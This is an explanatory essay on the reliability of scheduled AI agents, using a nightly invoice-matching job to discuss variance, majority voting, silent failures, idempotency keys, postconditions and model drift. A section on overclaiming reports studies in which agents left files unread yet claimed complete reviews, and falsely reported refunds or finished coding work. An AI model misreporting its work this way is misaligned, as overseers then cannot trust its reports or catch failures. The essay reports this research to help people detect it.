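The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, to remove random sampling. Outcome consistency was still low for all the models, and the latest ones did not reliably do better in both sets of tasks. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Yagubyan's agents varied the order less, perhaps because most of the tasks needed only two or three calls.

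Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs vary more. Smaller models may also score well partly because a weak model that fails a task every time counts as perfectly consistent. Paying for a more capable model therefore doesn't guarantee more consistent runs.

The number of steps in a job may also matter. In *ARIA*, Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026) had agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 run six tests of a car's touchscreen software five times each. Checking the status bar and switching Bluetooth on or off gave the same result every time. Switching on a Wi-Fi access point, deep in the menus, took about 80 model calls per run and produced one "OK", two reports of a fault and two errors. Azevedo and colleagues conclude that longer tests are less stable because each step is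 another chance to go wrong. But one test with about 67 calls per run found a real fault in the language menu all five times. Azevedo and colleagues also write that runs agree whenever they reach a verdict, although the Wi-Fi test produced both an "OK" and fault reports.

Difficulty alone may affect consistency less in the best models. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading systems were about equally consistent on easy, medium and hard tasks. But the hard tasks were those that no agent solved in any run, so agents may have been failing in the same way each time.

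The most recent measurements come from programming. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven current models five times on each of 100 tasks. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks in all five runs. Some of those 80 may be tasks that no model ever completed, so the figure may partly reflect difficulty rather than inconsistency. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 67.3% and 63.7%, with partial credit for incomplete work. The researchers chose the tasks for their difficulty, so an easier nightly job should go better.

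### A steady average can hide changing results

Two runs can have the same average score but succeed on different tasks. Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, measured this with a system whose agents write and run code to process data. The system answered the same 100 database questions three times with each of three models, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed where the provider supported one.

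| Model | Correct in each run | Always right | Always wrong | Changed between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56, 51, 50 | 38 | 41 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 60, 60, 64 | 49 | 29 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68, 70, 70 | 65 | 28 | 7 |

(The second GPT-4o total should probably be 49, since the results for the separate types of question add up to that.)

DeepSeek-3.2 got 60 questions right in each of its first two runs, but the breakdown by type of question shows that at least eight answers changed. In the second run, the model got two more questions right about averages, one more about counting and one more about ranking, but one fewer in each of four other groups.

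Khurana calls a question deterministic if it had the same result in all three runs. Three runs are too few to establish that a question is deterministic, because an agent that answers a question correctly 90% of the time will still get it right three times in a row 73% of the time. The number of unstable questions is probably higher than the table shows.

Two runs of the accounts department's nightly email could also differ even when their totals match. If the agent lists 15 exceptions each time, four of the invoices on the second list may not be on the first. The runs therefore have to be compared invoice by invoice.

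### What 99% means over a year

A small chance of failure matters more when the job runs every night. Suppose the invoice agent gets the whole job right on 99% of nights, and the nights are independent:

expected failures = 365 × 0.01 = 3.65

chance of a year without failure = 0.99³⁶⁵ = 2.6%

For an even chance of a year without failure, the agent would have to succeed on 99.81% of nights.

The 2.6% figure assumes that nights are independent, though the expected number of failures doesn't depend on this. A single cause, such as a supplier's new invoice layout, could make the job fail every night for a week. When failures cluster like this, more years pass without any, and the years that do have failures have more of them.

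Each night also has 200 invoices, so a 99% chance of getting them all right requires a very low error rate per invoice. If errors on different invoices are independent, the agent can misjudge only about one invoice in 20,000 to reach 99% (0.99995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99). An agent that misjudged 1% of invoices would get through only 13% of nights without an error. This is a strong reason to leave the 185 routine invoices to the script.

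### Taking a majority vote

A company that can't make single runs reliable enough can run the agent three times and take the majority answer. The vote is right if all three runs are right or if exactly two of them are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each run is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a majority vote of three runs is right 99.3% of the time. For a nightly job, the expected number of failures over a year falls from about 18 to fewer than three, while model use costs about three times as much. Voting helps only if a single run is right more than half the time. If each run were right 40% of the time, the vote would be right only 35% of the time.

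The calculation assumes that errors are independent between runs, but runs of the same model with the same prompt make many of the same errors. Suppose the agent is wrong 5% of the time, and four of those five percentage points come from totals without tax, which it misreads in every run. Voting can't remove these errors. It removes nearly all the rest, so the success rate rises from 95% to about 96% instead of 99.3%.

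Khurana's figures show how much a majority vote would have helped in real runs. DeepSeek-3.2 gave 184 correct answers over three runs, so of the 22 questions whose results changed between runs, it got 15 right twice and seven right once. A majority vote would therefore have answered 64 of the 100 questions correctly, compared with an average of 61.3 for a single run. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would have raised the result from 69.3 to 71. If all the questions had been equally difficult and the errors independent, the votes would have scored about 67 for DeepSeek-3.2 and 78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Voting can't correct the questions that a model got wrong every time, of which DeepSeek-3.2 had 29 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 28.

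Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the same warning about systems with several agents, citing experiments in which agents based on the same model often failed together. Engineers therefore can't simply multiply the agents' separate reliabilities. Using three different models may reduce the shared errors, but none of them would have a rule for what the company means by "small differences".

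Voting also goes wrong if the runs act before anyone has counted the votes. Three runs with access to the ledger may post the same invoice three times and send the accounts department three emails. Yagubyan mentions duplicate emails as a risk whenever somebody simply reruns an agent.

The runs therefore have to work on the same copy of the data and return only proposals, such as an order number and either "post" or "list" for each invoice. Ordinary code can then count the votes, post each approved invoice once and send one email. The code should count votes separately for each invoice, since three complete lists will seldom be identical. The company can also require all three runs to agree before the code posts an invoice, and send every split vote to an accountant. At the odds for temperature 1, three independent runs would split on the €1,012 invoice on about 59% of nights, and all three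 would vote to post it on another 39%.

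## How does anyone learn that a run went wrong?

A silent failure is a run that the scheduler reports as successful although the job didn't do its task or did it wrongly. Suppose the agent skips 40 of the 200 invoices but reports in its final message that it processed them all. The process exits with code 0, and the scheduler shows a green status. The accounts department may not learn of the mistake until a supplier asks a month later why the company hasn't paid.

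### What happens to an error

If the ledger's database refuses a connection, the script's call to `post_to_ledger` raises an error. The script doesn't handle that error, so it stops and returns a non-zero exit code. When an agent's tool call fails in the same way, the model receives the error message and may retry, try another method or write its final message. In each case the agent's loop can end normally with code 0, even if the model writes in its final message that nothing reached the ledger.

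ConnectOnion's *The pipeline that succeeded without doing the work* (2026) describes four agent jobs that ran one after another overnight. The first reached its step limit, printed "Task incomplete" and exited with code 0. The scheduler marked it as successful and started the other three, which depended on work the first hadn't finished. In the morning, only the printed message revealed the problem. Raising the step limit made the run more expensive and didn't fix the misleading exit code.

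Scripts can fail silently too. If the transfer of supplier invoices breaks down, `load_invoices` may return an empty list. The script then skips its loop, mails an empty list of exceptions and exits with code 0. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (2026) describes a real program that ran every 60 seconds to mark shows as live once they should have started. The server lacked time zone data, and the function that needed it returned empty text instead of an error, so the program never marked a show as live.

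A programmer who finds such a gap can close it by adding one line, such as "stop with an error if the list is empty", and the script will run that check every time. Adding the same sentence to an agent's prompt makes the agent more likely to stop, but doesn't guarantee it.

### What a green status means

Claude Code's list of past runs shows the word "Error" beside a failed run and no word beside a successful one. Anthropic says these outcomes describe how the session ended, "not whether Claude completed the work your prompt describes". When the product was still called routines, Anthropic defined a green status as a session that started and exited without an infrastructure error. Blocked network requests and missing tools show up only in the transcript. If the invoice agent lost its connection to the ledger, its row could look the same as on any other night.

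Codex has a similar problem with runs that find nothing. According to OpenAI, findings go to the user's inbox, and the app automatically archives runs with nothing to report. In read-only mode, tool calls that need the network fail. An agent that checks an online service for faults might therefore find none because it couldn't connect, and the app might archive that run along with the successful checks. OpenAI advises users to review the first few outputs, which helps if the connection is missing from the start but not if it fails months later.

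The Hermes agent can deliberately suppress a message by including a special marker in its reply, which stops the scheduler from sending it. Nous Research advises against letting the agent put the marker inside a longer explanation, because the scheduler would then suppress the explanation too.

The invoice job should therefore send an email even on nights without exceptions. The accounts department learns much more from "200 invoices received, 200 posted, 0 exceptions" than from an empty inbox, provided that ordinary code counts the invoices.

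### How often agents report work they didn't do

The agent shouldn't do the counting, because agents often misstate how much they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as a company's program code or a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection was small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers compared the agents' final reports with their traces, and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. They also hid defects in the files.

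| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Hidden defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 77% |

The agents left at least one file unread in 68% of the 1,140 runs, and the report was misleading in four out of five of those incomplete runs. The agents that reported a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

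Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards a convincing report, since the grader may not check whether the agent did the work, but they didn't test this explanation. They chose large, tangled collections because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so the rates they found don't apply to every job. However, opening 200 invoices one by one is a similarly long, dull task.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' closing messages in simulated customer service with the state of the database. In airline and retail tasks, just under half of the failures ended with the agent falsely claiming success, such as reporting a refund it had never issued. Those cases made up about 10% of all airline and retail runs.

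In telecom tasks, only 3% of failures ended that way. The simulated customer could check the result independently, which may have discouraged false claims. Advani doesn't treat this as proven, because only one group of tasks worked like that. Nobody checks the invoice agent's work at 02:00 unless the company adds a check.

The rates also depend on the model and the task. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic measured dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But in the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of its 53 incomplete runs. A company can't assume that a low rate on one task will hold for its own.

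Advani tested whether a second model could read each trace and judge if the run had succeeded. The best of five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught 13% of the false successes when it flagged the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious. Flagging runs at random would have caught 10%. The judges tended to accept confident wording as evidence of success. A much simpler program, trained on the words in earlier runs, caught 72% while flagging the same share of runs, though half of its alarms were false and it needs examples from the same kind of work. Newer models may judge better, but a query to the ledger shows directly whether the run succeeded.

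### Silent failures in one system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs on a Mac. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the output discovered about 70% of them, for example because a summary looked shallow or hadn't arrived. The system's 4,286 automated tests kept passing during most of the incidents, partly because Wu included only silent failures, which excludes any fault that a test caught in time.

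One of the jobs collected themes from about 290 notes every night. A damaged character in a note made a request to the model fail, and a logging function printed the error message where the next step expected data. The model turned several of these messages into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), which the user received as an ordinary digest. No alarm went off, because every program in the chain had finished normally. The most important fix was a one-line change that sent error messages to a separate output.

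The 60-day failure was in a backup to an external disk. macOS was denying the scheduled job access to the disk, and it also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned empty results, which the diagnosis program recorded as normal. Wu ruled out six other explanations over several weeks before finding the refusals in the operating system's log. The tools now record "access denied" separately from "nothing found".

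In the 13-hour case, an agent saved a note that it had finished a task and happened to name the file `HEARTBEAT.md`, a name the surrounding software reserved for a control file. As long as the file had text in it, the model answered every message with a standard acknowledgement, which the software removed before delivery, so the user got no replies.

Wu studied a single system as its owner, with Claude's help, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Most of the causes also occur in ordinary software. Invented content reached the user in only four of the 22 incidents, and in one of those a simple backup program produced it without a model. But invented content is harder to notice than a missing message because it looks like a normal result.

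### Runs that never start

A run that never starts leaves no exit code or trace. One of Wu's jobs passed its tests and went into service, but it never ran because nobody had added its line to the cron table. In *Cron automation stopped running*, Shahar_Barak reported a similar problem to Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool with scheduled agents. Cursor confirmed that the automation was still active but had stopped starting on schedule, and that the system had recorded no failed run.

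Schedulers for ordinary code have the same weakness. *Scheduled trigger stops firing silently, survives every documented remediation* is a developer's account of a five-minute timer on Atlassian's platform that stopped in August 2026 and restarted about 36 hours later without a known cause. The scheduling company Upstash reported in *QStash US Region* (2026) that a bug in May put some customers' schedules into an inconsistent state.

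Agents can also miss runs for a few reasons of their own. Anthropic rejects further runs once a customer reaches the usage limit, unless the customer has agreed to pay for more. If a task's GitHub connection expires, the service skips the task's runs for up to 72 hours and then turns the task off.

### Runs that happen twice

Many schedulers restart a failed job automatically. Restarting is safe only if doing the job twice has the same effect as doing it once, a property that programmers call idempotence:

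f(f(x)) = f(x)

Setting an invoice's status to "matched" is idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing, but repeating a ledger entry adds a second line. In the example of the 02:20 crash, a careless restart could post the first run's 90 matches again.

Two runs can also overlap. tianpan.co's *Silent Async Agent Failures* (2026) describes a program that waits 28 seconds for a model, gives up and sends the request again. The first request finishes three seconds later, so both are active. An agent that is slow on a busy night may still be working when the scheduler starts the next run.

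The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that identifies a piece of work. Before the ledger accepts an entry, it checks whether it already has one with the same key. Some systems build the key from the full text of the request, which works for a script because it sends the same request each time. An agent may word it differently:

```
run 1:  post_to_ledger(invoice="881", order="4471", note="Matched, 12 euros over")
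run 2:  post_to_ledger(invoice="881", order="4471", note="Small difference accepted")
```

The notes differ, so the keys differ and the ledger accepts both entries. Yagubyan found that agents vary their arguments more than their choice of tools, so this problem is realistic. A random key for each attempt would fail in the same way.

tianpan.co's *Event-Driven Agent Scheduling* recommends building the key from business facts, such as the account, the type of job and the period. For the ledger, the supplier's number and the invoice number are enough. Adding the date of the run would let the same invoice through again the next night. A single key for the whole night would cause the opposite error if the first run had already saved it, because the restarted job would then skip the invoices that the first run hadn't reached.

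Ordinary code should take both numbers from the stored invoice, so the agent can't change them. The ledger should also save the key and the entry in one step. Otherwise, a crash between the two saves could leave an entry without a key, and the next run would post it again.

### Checks that need no model

A postcondition is a statement about the result that ordinary code can check after the run. *Silent Success* (tianpan.co, 2026) advises checking the actual results instead of the agent's account of them: "diff the world, not the prose". For the invoice job, the checking program would read the incoming invoices, the ledger and the mail server's records, and ignore the agent's final message.

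| Postcondition | What it would miss |
|---|---|
| Every invoice received yesterday is either in the ledger or on the exceptions list, exactly once | Invoices that never reached the company's system; invoices posted to the wrong order |
| Every posted invoice has an existing order from the same supplier, and the amounts differ by no more than 1% of the order | A mix-up between two similar orders from one supplier; a correct invoice that the agent wrongly listed as an exception |
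| The total of all invoices received equals the total posted plus the total listed | Two errors that cancel out; the right amount in the wrong account |
| The mail server accepted exactly one email to the accounts department, and it names every listed invoice | Wrong reasons for the exceptions; an email that nobody reads |

The first postcondition would catch the 40 skipped invoices, whatever the agent wrote about them. It would also catch an invoice posted in one run and listed as an exception in a restarted run. The third postcondition would catch an agent that posts a €1,012 invoice as €1,000, an amount that would pass the 1% test.

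Balancing totals, an old bookkeeping tool, can't show whether money went to the right place. Red Hat gives the example of a billing agent that charged account B instead of account A. The billing system accepted the $4,000 charge, and the overall total would have been correct.

The second postcondition repeats most of the old script. To write it, the company has to replace "small differences" with a number. The postcondition will also reject a €500 bill for half of a €1,000 order, even if the agent was right to accept it, so an accountant would need to look at such cases. All four checks run after the agent has acted, so they detect a wrong posting but don't prevent it unless the company holds the changes for approval.

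These checks don't help if the checking program doesn't run either, so the company needs an alarm for missing results. Once all four postconditions hold, the checking program saves a dated confirmation. At 06:00 a separate program looks for that confirmation and alerts a named person if it isn't there. A signal sent when the job starts at 02:00 would show only that the scheduler works.

The alarm should run on a different machine from the agent and send its messages by a different route. During a nine-hour outage in Wu's system, three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter blocked the alerts, a monitoring program wrote a warning to a log without notifying anyone, and a restart program reported success without checking that the service was working.

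Limits on time and spending stop an agent that keeps repeating the same step. The harness could end the invoice run after two hours or at a set cost, but it must then return a non-zero exit code, which ConnectOnion's job failed to do. A limit on repeated failures can also stop the schedule itself. Swarms, a toolkit for building agents, can halt a job after a chosen number of errors in a row, but does not by default. Any success resets the count, so a failed run that reports success would reset it too.

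The checks need testing too. Wu found 67 checks that had been running empty code for months and passing every time. Wu discovered them after deliberately introducing a fault to test a new check, which failed to detect it. The company can test its alert by removing one invoice from a test copy of the ledger and seeing whether the alert arrives.

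## How can the job change when nobody has edited it?

The invoice job may meet its postconditions every night until October and then start to fail, although nobody at the company has edited the prompt or the schedule. If the suppliers' invoices look the same as before, the agent itself has probably changed. A lasting change of this kind is called drift. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) distinguishes silent updates from temporary fluctuations in performance. A slowdown on the provider's servers one evening ends without intervention, but a new system prompt stays in place until the provider changes it again.

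### The layers under a prompt

What happens in a run depends on the saved prompt and at least as much on the model's weights, the billions of numbers it acquired in training. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model unusually agreeable by giving too much importance to users' immediate approval. OpenAI reversed the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout, so users couldn't tell which version they were using.

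A job that uses the default model can also change when the provider changes that default. Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 5 the default for its Free and Pro plans from 30 June (*Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026). A task set up in May and left on the default may have run on a different model that night.

The software and hardware that the provider uses to run the model also change, which can affect its answers. In autumn 2025, complaints about Codex led OpenAI to assign a team of engineers to the problem full time. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports several small causes and no single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI removed it. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in how the software picked tokens made the model switch languages mid-sentence. The engineers also found two extra line breaks around the list of tools in each request, which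 were harmless.

OpenAI's older programming interface attaches a code to each response that identifies the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent one prompt with identical settings to six model names, 11,600 times each. Even the versions with dates in their names, which are supposed to stay fixed, each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the codes mean, and a new code doesn't prove that the model behaves differently. OpenAI is phasing the codes out, and its newer interface doesn't return them.

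The harness adds the system prompt and the default settings. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention three incidents that year in which users of the social network X got the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's maker, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. One of the default settings, reasoning effort, controls how long a model thinks before it answers.

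The job can change just because someone rewords the description of a tool or connector, which links the agent to an outside service such as an accounting program. Suppose the maker of the ledger tool changes its description from "posts a matched invoice" to "posts an approved invoice". The script never reads the description and would call the tool as before, but the agent reads it and may start listing every invoice as an exception because nobody has approved any.

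Memory and skills can change a job without any action by the provider. The sample Codex automation that rewrites the user's skills may also create new ones. In the prompt for it, OpenAI asks Codex to make changes only for a good reason and to let the user know. A user who overlooks that message may not realise the invoice job now follows different instructions.

A job that returns to the same conversation every night could also get worse over several months, even if every other layer stayed the same. When a conversation becomes too long, Codex has the model summarise it and then continues from the summary. Tibo found that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session grew.

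### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) traces weeks of complaints to three changes in the software around its models. The changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building agents) and Claude Cowork, the product closest to the invoice job.

| Change | In effect | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
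| Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| The system prompt limited the length of Claude's messages | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse programming |

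Anthropic made the first change deliberately, lowering Claude's default effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent answers in much less time. A message in the program explained the change and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. When a job runs unattended at 02:00, nobody is there to read such a message.

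The second change was meant to save money and time. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude has a record of why it made its earlier tool calls. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn and kept only the latest piece. A job that opens a fresh session each night would mostly have escaped this. But a Cowork run that stopped at 02:00 to ask for permission and got an answer at 08:30 could have lost its reasons for matching the first invoices.

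The third change was an instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 words in its final message, unless the task needed more. A list of 15 exceptions with reasons would hardly fit into 100 words, so the invoice agent would have had to decide whether its task needed more.

Two of the changes were active together from 26 March to 7 April. None of the three was active between 10 and 16 April, and then the new system prompt took effect. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

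Anthropic's tests and its employees' own use of Claude Code did not reproduce the problems at first. Many employees used a different build from the public one. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and it got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

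Several weeks of testing had found no sign of harm from the new system prompt. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic took the instruction out. It has since promised broader tests before every change to the prompt.

Anthropic's internal tests missed the problems caused by the second and third changes to Claude Code, but they did show a small loss in quality from the first, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* incorrectly concludes that the tests missed all three.

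The changes did not affect the API, the interface through which programmers call the model directly, so a company that called Opus 4.6 from its own harness would have noticed nothing. Claude Code sends the effort setting and the system prompt to the model with each request, so Anthropic could change both without changing the model's weights. Selecting Opus 4.6 by name in Claude Code would not have kept a company's job the same, because the job would still have used the new system prompt.

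InfoQ also quotes a user who pointed out that people working with Claude notice a drop in quality and can correct it, but in an automated chain the drop may only show up several tasks later. Another user reported that the instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. Others noticed that Claude Code passed parts of its work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, which was visible only in the detailed logs. So the owner of a scheduled job can learn something from a provider's announcements, but can't rely on them for a complete record of changes.

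### Measuring a change from outside

In an early study of such changes, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers several months apart and found large differences. Critics objected that some of these differences were in format rather than ability, but a change of format can still break a scheduled job if the next program expects "1012.00" and receives "€1,012". The study also compared versions that OpenAI had openly released as different, so it could not show that a supposedly fixed model had changed.

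Chauvin and colleagues' method, log-probability tracking, uses the probabilities that a model calculates for its next token instead of judging its answers. Some providers return these probabilities on request, as logarithms. In the earlier example, "post" had a probability of 73% at temperature 1 and "list" had 27%, which as natural logarithms are −0.31 and −1.31.

1. The researchers send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the leading tokens. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them.
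2. They repeat the request, because rounding and other customers' requests make the values fluctuate slightly.
3. They average the values for each token. If a token is missing from one response, they give it the lowest value in that response.
4. They do the same at a later time and calculate the average distance between the two sets of averages:

   S = average over all tokens of |earlier average − later average|

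5. A permutation test then estimates whether chance could explain the distance. A program mixes the earlier and later responses, splits them at random into two groups of the original size, and calculates S again. It does this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S is at least as large as it really was.

Suppose a single token has values of −0.30, −0.31 and −0.32 before and −0.40, −0.41 and −0.42 after. The averages are −0.31 and −0.41, so S, the distance between them, is 0.10. Six values can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, if the order of the groups counts. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give a distance of 0.10, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%, which is weak evidence. With ten responses on each side, there are 184,756 possible splits, and an equally clean separation would give a p-value of about 0.00001.

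One letter is enough because almost any change to a model's weights slightly shifts all its probabilities, whatever the topic. The researchers tested this on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Their method could detect the change after a single step of further training on one conversation. Given an altered and an unaltered model, it would rank the altered one as more changed about 91.5% of the time. A quiz of 100 algebra questions reached 87.8%, but the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap, so the difference in accuracy may be small. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, compared with $332 with the quiz.

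### What hourly checks found

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint is one provider's offer of one model, so the same model at two companies counts twice. They compared each day's 24 responses with those of the day before and flagged a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's usual level. They found 37 suspected changes.

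| Provider | Changes per year | Suspected changes | Years of observation, all endpoints together | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
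| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Chauvin and colleagues find this notable because users might expect such models to be especially stable. The raw count exaggerates the difference, though, because the providers of open-weight models also account for 31.5 of the 42.8 years of observation. These providers had about 1.1 changes per year of observation, compared with 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Azure (Microsoft's cloud, which also sells access to OpenAI's models).

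A model's stability may depend more on which company runs it than on whether its weights are public. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) followed one open-weight model, Kimi K2, at several providers in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. They sent each endpoint 800 short requests at a time and compared the answers with earlier ones. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's version flagged a change, while the version run by Moonshot, the model's creator, stayed stable throughout. In December, the checks also flagged Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to different hardware after a machine failed.

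Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Some of the 37 may therefore be false alarms. The strict threshold also probably excluded smaller changes.

The checks found no change in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o during the second half of 2025, but OpenAI's servers may still have changed. A few months later, Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 configuration codes for that version. The periods differ, but the two results suggest that most configuration changes are too small for the checks to flag.

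The method can't check endpoints that don't return log probabilities. The researchers got answers from 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, and only 23% of those returned log probabilities. The table contains no endpoint run by Anthropic or Google. The method can also miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a tendency to end responses sooner. And a provider could recognise the letter "x" as a test and return the old values.

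A more serious limit for the owner of a scheduled agent is that the checks query the API directly, so they would have missed all three Claude Code changes even if Anthropic had returned log probabilities.

### Detecting a change without log probabilities

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the model's ordinary output. They look for border inputs, short prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If the scores of the two tokens differ by d, the probability of the higher one is

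p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

where T is the temperature. With a perfect tie, d is zero and each token has a 50% chance. Now suppose a small update raises one score by 0.01. At temperature 1 its chance rises only to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001 it rises to 99.995%, so the other token practically disappears.

To find border inputs, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. Limited precision and rounding differences between batches make exact ties between the top tokens common, though in theory they should be extremely rare. The researchers then collect 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. A later check needs only three answers to each input. If an input that used to give two tokens now gives only one, day after day, the model has probably changed.

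Researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. They counted a change only if it followed at least four stable days and lasted at least four days, which excluded short disturbances. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for the model Mistral-7B to another with twice as many parameters. A job that asked for the old name would have received answers from the new model.

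Eight changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the endpoints and thresholds differ.

Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. However, when the researchers searched more widely for border inputs, on 131 endpoints, they left out any that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens, averaged over input and output. Claude Sonnet 5 launched at twelve times that limit. The search found border inputs at 78% of the endpoints but failed at two that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token was invisible. The method is therefore least tested on the expensive reasoning models that a company might choose for its ledger.

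### Checking the whole product

To catch a change in the harness, somebody has to run the product itself. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks every day and records how many it solves. The daily success rate has to move by almost 14 percentage points before the change is statistically significant. Over four weeks, or 1,400 tasks, a change of 2.3 points is enough. The system prompt behind the 3% drop was in use for only four days, or about 200 tasks, so the tracker would probably have missed the drop.

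A company can also look for drift in traces from daily work. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 stored Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls. Claude had shifted from reading code first towards editing it straight away, and its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's report doesn't confirm every detail, but the symptoms fit the changes it describes. A company that keeps the invoice agent's traces could make a similar comparison, for example by counting how often the agent opens the delivery note before it judges a part delivery.

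### Telling drift from variance

In its clearest form, drift makes the agent repeat the same error every night from a certain date, whereas run-to-run variance scatters errors over the year. If an update leads the agent to treat a €12 discrepancy on a €1,000 order as small, the agent will post every such invoice from then on. The lower reasoning effort in Claude Code lasted 34 nights, so a nightly job could have repeated the same error 34 times.

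A company can tell variance from drift by running the agent several times on the same copy of one night's data, without access to the ledger. If the runs disagree about an invoice, the cause is variance. If they agree but differ from how the agent regularly handled such invoices in the past, the agent has probably drifted. A majority vote doesn't help against drift, because every run uses the changed agent.

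Some cases are harder to classify. The Codex bug that switched languages affected fewer than one session in 400, so it might have occurred in a nightly job only once in a year or more, and the job's owner would have assumed it was chance. Chauvin and colleagues mention a larger case from 2025, in which faults in Anthropic's infrastructure affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. A user would have seen good and bad answers in no obvious order. A change like the 3% drop may also increase the number of scattered errors without making any particular error recur.

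Drift can cause trouble even when it improves the agent's work. A better model might start finding the delivery notes for half-delivered orders and post those invoices correctly. An accountant who is used to seeing them on the exceptions list may then enter them a second time by hand.

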